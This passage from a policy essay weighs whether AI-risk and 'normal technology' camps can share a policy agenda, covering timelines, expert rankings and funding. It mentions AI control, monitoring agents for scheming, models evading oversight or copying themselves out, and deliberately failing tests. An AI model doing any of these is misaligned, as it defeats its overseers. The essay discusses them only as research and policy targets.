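Narayanan and Kapoor had reached a similar view by the time they were working on the joint statement. Their AI as Normal Technology guide says that common ground in policy matters more than agreement in beliefs. They doubt anyone can find a coherent position halfway between the two worldviews, because each is a set of closely connected beliefs about how technology affects society, and combining them may produce contradictions.

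*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is so different from earlier technologies, defenders must not fall behind attackers, and the United States and its allies must keep control of AI's direction. The concern for defenders fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice well. But the concern for Western control could just as easily justify keeping chips and model weights scarce, so the two sides might disagree about the next policy they discussed.

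### Testing the argument

The case for acting on an incompletely theorized agreement has three premises:

1. The dispute is intractable for now.
2. The problem is urgent.
3. The measure is concrete.

If these hold, and each side expects the measure to help, the two sides should support it and leave their dispute for later.

The first premise is fairly safe for the question of whether AI systems have goals, which experiments have not settled. But much of the disagreement between these authors is about speed, which is a more tractable question. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself, so his critics can look for evidence of one.

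Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, plan regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first round, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that the agents wrote. If reviewers accept papers by later agents, both camps will learn something about how fast AI is advancing, but not whether the agents have goals, because a tool could also write a good paper.

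Such evidence may also change fewer minds than hoped. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect AI to affect the world slowly even if its capabilities advance rapidly.

Stix and Maas admit that they assume urgency when they recommend such agreements, and that others might dispute it. By 2026 there is a good case for urgency even if AI is only a tool. The number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software has risen by more than 1,000%, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. A hospital with old software therefore has little time to repair it. Someone who expects a misaligned superintelligence within a few years is also in a hurry, but mainly to change what AI companies do.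 So the two sides can agree that action is urgent but disagree about what to do first.

Shared lists are weakest on concrete detail. Stix and Maas warn that a careless agreement may cover only vague principles, such as "responsible AI development", which give nobody a clear instruction. They regard this as the worst outcome, because the parties stop examining their differences without gaining a working policy. The Asterisk statement is more specific, but it calls for independent auditors without specifying who would choose them, what they would test or what a company must do if it failed. Ball and Kokotajlo were more concrete about whistleblowers, since they pointed to an existing legal text.

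Filling in the missing details often means returning to the two pictures of AI. An auditor with limited time, for example, has to choose between tests for misuse and tests for misalignment. If a court later has to interpret an unclear audit law, it may ask what the law was for, and the law's supporters would give different answers.

Stix and Maas also worry that a quick agreement could end a debate too early, when more argument might have led both sides to a better policy. Suppose one side favours open release and the other wants to keep the strongest models secret. With more discussion, both might come to prefer giving many vetted defenders access to those models without releasing the weights. A joint statement that omits the subject does nothing to encourage that discussion. But this group of authors doesn't seem to have stopped arguing so far. When they published the statement, they were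 also working together on measurements that might show which of them was right.

### How brittle is the agreement?

Stix and Maas also worry that such agreement is brittle. People who haven't examined their differences may not know what would end their agreement, so it can break down without warning. The canteen colleagues might discover this if a new farm began selling cheap, low-carbon beef.

The joint statement partly addresses this problem by describing where its authors' expectations differ. Narayanan and Kapoor even accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or was no longer useful. But the statement also contains more theory than a policy agreement needs. Its authors could have endorsed auditing without saying anything about the state of AI in 2029.

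One of their forecasts has held up poorly. They expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in a plane that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites this result as evidence that AI can do original work. AI systems have solved many other open mathematical problems since.

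At least for mathematics, the statement's forecast failed more than two years before its date, because a model that settles an 80-year-old question has discovered something new. One could object that mathematics is not an experimental science and that people chose the problems, but the forecast was about new science in general. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that some of the most valuable knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, such as drug tests, which AI can't simply speed up.

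Forecasts of strong AGI have moved a lot too. When "AI 2027" appeared, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. By the time of the joint statement, the medians were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

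Three months later, the forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That level of ability is close to what the joint statement calls strong AGI.

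Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. They published the update quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions.

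The joint statement therefore appeared when one side's forecasts were later than they had been that April and much later than they are now. This probably made it easier to agree about the near future. The forecasts could move back again, and an agreement that depended on them would be hard to maintain, but most of the shared policies don't depend on them much.

| Shared policy | Does it rely on strong AGI being years away? |
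|---|---|
| Alignment research, backed by other safeguards | Partly, because one side trusts the other safeguards only for weaker systems |
| No autonomous control of critical systems | No |
| Transparency, auditing and protection for whistleblowers | Not in principle, though laws take time to pass |
| Expertise in government | Yes, for much of its value |
| Spread of AI through the economy | Yes, more than any other |
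| Watching for a secret intelligence explosion | No, and it matters more if the date is near |

Expertise in government is useful whenever strong AGI arrives, but only if the expertise is in place by then. Suppose a government created an expert agency in January 2026 and took three years to staff it. If strong AGI arrived in January 2033, the fully staffed agency would have had four years to prepare. If strong AGI arrived at the end of 2027, the agency would still be hiring.

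Support for the spread of AI is the point of agreement that depends most on the forecast, because both sides expected AI to remain mostly a tool for some years. If misaligned superhuman systems are a year away, every company that lets AI run its accounts or software gives those systems another foothold. One could still support using current models while opposing the development of stronger ones, but companies usually upgrade when a better model comes out, so they would have to hold off.

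The shared list has therefore survived the new forecasts fairly well, but one side now thinks it falls far short of what is needed. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. The joint statement doesn't commit its authors to a pause or slowdown. A worldwide halt would also require restrictions on computing power, which the statement doesn't mention.

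On the same day in November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues published nearly the opposite advice. They want resilience to become central, with alignment as just one of many defences. They concede that slowing change can gain time, but criticise people who treat slower progress in capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. Both sides could probably sign the six policies again, but they now differ more about what else to do.

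### What the agreement has produced

Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that even the relatively easy policies would be a huge challenge in practice. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, they reported that agreement on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers had not yet led to concrete US federal action.

They blame the way American government works. To make society more resilient, Congress has to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies, companies and local institutions have to cooperate. Over several decades, the federal government has accumulated procedures and ways to block decisions. Restricting AI companies is easier, because the executive branch can often do it alone, and more satisfying, because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

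Federal actions in the rest of 2026 mostly fit this explanation. The export controls on Claude models and the limits on rented chips restrict who can use advanced AI, a subject the joint statement leaves out. The White House task force's reported demand that companies disclose unauthorised behaviour by AI agents is closer to the items on the shared list.

States have done more, since California and New York have both passed incident reporting laws, although California's came before the joint statement.

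This counts somewhat against Stix and Maas's assumption that experts have more influence when they appear united. But a year is a short time to judge by, and Congress might have done even less if the two sides had kept quarrelling in public. One reader of the Asterisk statement thanked its authors for making it harder to use disagreement among experts as a reason to abandon caution. The scientists who opposed missile defences also needed a decade or more to get their treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, so they can wait that long for some of the shared policies, but Lifland and Kokotajlo think there may be only about a year left.

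## Does the label "robust" hide disputes about priorities?

The objection to calling interventions robust is that people can agree to support a measure without agreeing on how much to spend on it, what to do first or what to give up to fund it. These choices matter on any timeline, since people who think there is only a year left can't do everything on a shared list, and people who expect decades still have limited money and staff. Suppose a regulator can hire twenty technical specialists. Someone who fears misaligned agents and someone who fears careless hospitals may both want it to test models, collect incident reports and inspect companies' security, but want to divide the specialists among those tasks in almost opposite ways. According to the objection, people who call these measures robust treat agreement that they are worth doing as if it were agreement about their priority.

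### Do the shared measures rank high?

Most statements of agreement don't rank priorities, so they can't show whether the label "robust" hides disputes about them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) note in *Expert Survey* that overviews such as the first Singapore Consensus describe research directions without putting them in order. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 took part. Respondents chose categories they knew about and rated each area in them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. *Importance* was whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. *Tractability* was whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25 for each of the 76 areas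 that enough people had rated.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 5 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
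| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 31 |
| Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 3.57 | 3.50 | 12.50 | 49 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 58 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

Evaluations rank well whichever picture one starts from. Tests for weapons, which matter mainly for misuse, are almost tied with tests for scheming, which matter mainly on the agentic picture. The other shared measures rank lower. Interpretability ranks 13th when researchers are applying their methods and 60th when they are tracing circuits. Weight security would tie with cyber evaluations for 11th place on importance alone, but it falls to 31st because respondents doubted that $10 million would buy much of it. A government with $1 billion to spend might reasonably rank it far higher.

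Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, an agenda the company wrote with RAND, contains a similar split between cost-effectiveness and importance. The most cost-effective priorities are shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important ones tend to need government action or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out.

A single rating can change the survey's rankings substantially. Only three people rated evaluations for weapons, and if one of them had rated the area's importance 3 instead of 5, it would have dropped from 2nd place to 14th. The scores also can't establish that anything ranks high on the non-agentic picture, because O'Brien and colleagues don't separate respondents by their view of agency. They left out governance and dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, including every area under fairness, accountability,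 ethics and privacy. Someone who expects harm to come from institutions would probably start with those areas, which include methods for reducing the concentration of power.

### Where the money goes

Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* quotes an analysis of the technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had recorded for 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks, which are among the shared interventions, received 68% of the $28 million, or about $19 million.

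Two years later the sums are much larger, and the biggest ones go elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the foundation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The foundation expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It doesn't break these totals down by type of work, but it names some large grants. Redwood Research, which is known for "AI control", will get more than $70 million over two years. AI control covers methods meant to keep a system safe even if it is trying to escape oversight. Epoch AI will get $68 million over three years for data and benchmarks that both camps use. The largest grant, $160 million, is for alignment research at Resolution, a new organisation. Resolution writes in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it wants to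 align superintelligence, which it thinks might arrive in the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor have signed a statement in favour of alignment research, but they would surely expect less from this project than Kokotajlo would.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders who together expect to give about $1.85 billion this year, though the digest relies partly on best guesses and some of the money appears twice. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half. The others have quite different priorities. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on resilience covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. Jaan Tallinn, who funds much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmaking, wants speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. Either could call evaluations robust without changing what they spend most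 on.

Funders still have to choose between projects, despite the reply that budgets have grown so fast that choosing one no longer means refusing another. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. But it still expects to turn down many good proposals, and its main constraint is now staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Manifund counts 43 grant staff on the foundation's AI-focused teams, an average of about $23 million each if they give away $1 billion. A grantmaker with one free month still has to decide whether to investigate a project on hospital software or one on scheming.

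### Would somebody else have paid?

A project that everyone wants may go ahead without a philanthropist's help. AI companies have commercial reasons to protect their weights and to fix errors that annoy customers. They also pay for some outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support along with several philanthropies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who share more than $5 million. Their projects include detecting biological threats and building tools to monitor AI agents for scheming, so the companies' funding isn't limited to one view of machine agency.

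Suppose an evaluation project would do 10 units of good, but there is an 80% chance that a company would fund it anyway. A grant then adds only 2 units on average. A second project would do 6 units of good if the agentic picture is right and none otherwise, and nobody else will fund it. The second project is the better use of the grant if the agentic picture has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, even though only one side thinks the project is worthwhile. This comparison slightly undervalues the evaluation grant, because the company may spend the money it saves on other safety work, although it may also spend it on building models faster.

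Work that people agree is important often still lacks funding. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) maps the funding for independent research on how AI could help attackers, which almost everyone in this dispute thinks is important. Public cybersecurity programmes and philanthropists who fund AI safety rarely support it. The Forum estimates that philanthropists spend about $1 on AI safety and security for every $400 invested in advancing AI capabilities, and that almost none of that $1 goes to cyber research. This has begun to change. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation announced a five-year, $100 million programme that makes protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats a core priority.

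Securing the infrastructure AI runs on is another shared aim with few people working on it. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist* estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced the field with existential risk in mind, the equivalent of perhaps 40 to 60 working full-time.

Companies may even have a reason to avoid some shared work. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can have an incentive to understate what their models can do, because low scores make it easier to meet regulatory standards. Companies might therefore underinvest in research on detecting hidden capabilities and deliberate failure in tests. Sixteen respondents rated this area, more than any other, and their ratings varied the least. Outside funding probably adds a good deal here, though some companies, including Anthropic, have done research of this kind.

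A subtler problem is *safetywashing*, the practice of presenting ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety. A 2024 paper of that name by Richard Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rise along with their general capabilities. A funder who pays to raise such a score may be buying an improvement that the next generation of models would have brought anyway.

Safety scores that rise with capability are a concern whether AI is a tool or an agent, but for different reasons. If AI is a tool, a more capable model at least makes fewer mistakes, although it also gives criminals more help. If AI systems are agents, a more capable one may be harder to control, so a rising safety score could be a bad sign. Even someone who sees AI as a tool shouldn't assume that general progress will make it reliable. The Federation of American Scientists warns that rising accuracy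 on standard tests can hide slower progress in consistency, robustness and predictability, so research on those could still be useful.

Safety research can also speed up capabilities. The top-ranked area in the survey was predicting which abilities emerge as models grow, and one respondent worried that advances in dual-use capabilities could cancel out its safety benefits.

### Bets on one picture

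A search for measures that both sides support will tend to pass over those that help only if one side's view is right. Some of these would matter most if that view is right, like the research on hidden goals in the invented funder's table. Research on making AI systems accept shutdown, known as corrigibility, is a real example. Manifund reports that the Corrigibility Research Fund's first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and that the fund has paid another $75,000 in prizes. On the other side, the joint statement left out a free press and fair labour markets, which Narayanan and Kapoor had put first.

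However, one-sided work isn't always short of money. Resolution's grant alone is more than 700 times what the corrigibility fund has paid out, and Resolution reports that the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation.

How a funder makes decisions may matter more than how many people support a cause. If a panel funds only what every member likes, a project that half consider vital and half pointless will always lose to one that everybody finds fairly useful. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to approve grants outside its usual rounds. These arrangements let funders support projects that only some people value without settling the dispute, but they also make it easier to fund a project that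 most people would think harmful.

A public regulator has less freedom to act on a single view of AI. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence. They add that regulators shouldn't apply one standard of evidence to every kind of risk. Researchers can count how often hospital software misses sepsis, but they can't responsibly stage a fully realistic escape by a dangerous model. The evidence for loss of control may therefore look weaker even if the danger is comparable, and a regulator who waited for equally strong evidence would end up neglecting it. The argument needs some limit, because people could use it to defend any alarming idea without evidence.

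### Reasons found afterwards

A researcher who has spent ten years on a method has an interest in finding that both pictures recommend it, and a clever researcher can usually think of a reason why each does. Suppose half of all proposed measures help on both pictures, and their advocates can always explain how. Suppose advocates can also give two plausible explanations, one for each picture, for 60% of the measures that don't help on both. Then hearing two plausible explanations should raise our confidence that a measure helps on both pictures only from 50% to about 63%.

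The survey provides some mixed evidence about this. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written key publications in the areas the survey covered. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or more on both questions. The responses were anonymous, so nobody can check whether people favoured their own work. But respondents didn't rate everything close to their own work highly. The three people who rated "double descent and overparameterization", a topic in the theory of neural networks, gave it an average importance of 2.

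People with an interest in a conclusion can still be right, and a useful sign is whether they also name work that fails their test. Narayanan and Kapoor do this by admitting that their fourth group of policies might make a superintelligence harder to control. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving writes that most of the foundation's work would be worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off, but doesn't say which work wouldn't be.

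The foundation has at least changed its work in response to its beliefs. Last year it started a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other teams hedge across different arrival dates. It doesn't describe a similar hedge across views of machine agency.

### Different threats, different remedies

Giving several threats one name can also hide a dispute. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition may have different causes and need different safeguards.

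Even misuse covers threats that need different remedies. The usual example is a terrorist who gets a model's help with a biological weapon. A developer can make this harder by training the model to refuse, removing dangerous knowledge from its training data and guarding the weights. It would also be misuse if a president used AI to make an election meaningless, or an AI company's chief executive used it to seize power. Most of these safeguards do little against people who have authority over the model and may be able to use a version that never refuses. Such people are more likely to fail if others find out what they are doing, which takes transparency about what companies have built, protection for whistleblowers and strict rules about who can use unrestricted versions.

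The two sets of remedies overlap a little. If the ordinary version of a model refuses to help with a coup, a chief executive planning one has to ask for an unrestricted version, and somebody may notice. But a funder could spend its whole "misuse" budget on filters and weight security and do almost nothing about the concentration of power. Rules that keep powerful models in very few hands could increase that concentration.

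The best counterargument is that shared work builds the evidence and capacity people need to settle their priorities later. Uuk and colleagues note that persuasion and self-replication matter for misuse as well as for loss of control, so tests of either can inform both debates. The Federation of American Scientists thinks several camps could support better measurement, more transparency and agencies whose staff can judge what developers and critics tell them. A government with all three would be better able to choose between more contested policies.

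For this to work, the evidence has to accumulate. The Paris Peace Forum found that teams testing AI's cyber abilities use their own benchmarks, with different access to models and different amounts of computing power, so others can't easily compare or check their results. A team with little computing power may also conclude that a model can't do a task that it could do with more.

To help settle priorities, shared work must also produce evidence that bears on the disputed question. Another hundred hacking tests would show more precisely what models can do, but not whether they have goals. Tests of how models behave when they have an opportunity to deceive therefore seem a better choice than another simulated network for hacking tests, even if the results are harder to interpret.

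### How much of the dispute is about agency?

Agency is only one of six disagreements that the Federation of American Scientists finds among the three camps it describes. The camps also disagree about what to study (models, products or institutions), which past technologies to compare AI with, what counts as evidence, how fast AI will change the world, and whether safety means preventing accidents, stopping attackers or keeping control of a misaligned system.

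Suppose everyone agreed tomorrow about whether AI systems will have goals. Some arguments about priorities would end, but many would not.

| Dispute | What would happen to it |
|---|---|
| How much to spend on corrigibility and on detecting scheming | Agreement would largely settle it |
| Whether to slow AI development now | It would continue, mainly over how soon AI will surpass people |
| Whether companies may publish weights | It would continue, over whether attackers or defenders gain more |
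| Whether a government may license developers | It would continue, over when the state may restrict people |
| How to stop leaders using AI to seize power | It would hardly change |

A recent survey of experts also suggests agency is only part of the problem. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts predicted dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation would be the most severe risks. Competition and weaponisation don't require machines with goals. According to *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post about the same study, the 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophic outcome could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If three quarters of the risks could be catastrophic, calling a risk catastrophic hardly helps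 anyone decide what to work on first.

### Four checks

Before calling a measure a hedge, a funder or legislator can check four things, which would answer much of the charge that the label "robust" hides disputes about priorities. Monitoring AI agents, which came fourth in the survey, is a good test case.

To call an intervention robust, each picture should provide a reason for it that a person could accept while giving the other picture no credence. Monitoring meets this standard because a bank wants to know when its agent has misread an instruction or a hacker has taken it over, and someone who fears scheming wants to catch an agent working against its operator. "The other side might be right" doesn't count as a second reason, because it would justify almost any intervention.

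Both reasons for a measure should lead to the same specification. Monitoring only partly meets this test, because the random sample that satisfies a bank would miss most rare evasions. Funders sometimes choose openly between specifications. Ohio State's *Event Recap* describes a Schmidt Sciences programme offering $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability research on methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. A team that wanted to find out why a sepsis model fails might not qualify. If the two pictures of machine agency require different versions of a measure, a funder should budget for two projects and compare each with the alternatives.

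The measure should also have a net benefit on both pictures, after accounting for what the money and staff could have achieved elsewhere, the chance that somebody else would have funded it, and any side effects. According to O'Brien and colleagues, respondents warned that monitoring AI agents overlaps with ordinary surveillance, and wanted funders to prioritize systems outside direct government control. This overlap matters more to people who fear institutions. If a ministry could read everything that citizens' AI agents did for them, monitoring might have no net benefit on the non-agentic picture, however many errors it caught.

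Finally, people should write down a rule for changing course before the results arrive. Of Resolution's $160 million grant, $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. That condition controls the size of the project, but doesn't specify which findings would lead the funder to spend the money on something else. A funder of monitoring could promise to review its first 1,000 serious incidents and, if fewer than 5% involved an agent evading controls without outside influence, move half its budget for detecting scheming to preventing errors and hijacking. Someone who holds the agentic picture would object that a low count might only mean that the monitors had missed other evasions. To address this, the funder could have testers plant evasions and move the money only if the monitors caught, say, 90% of them.
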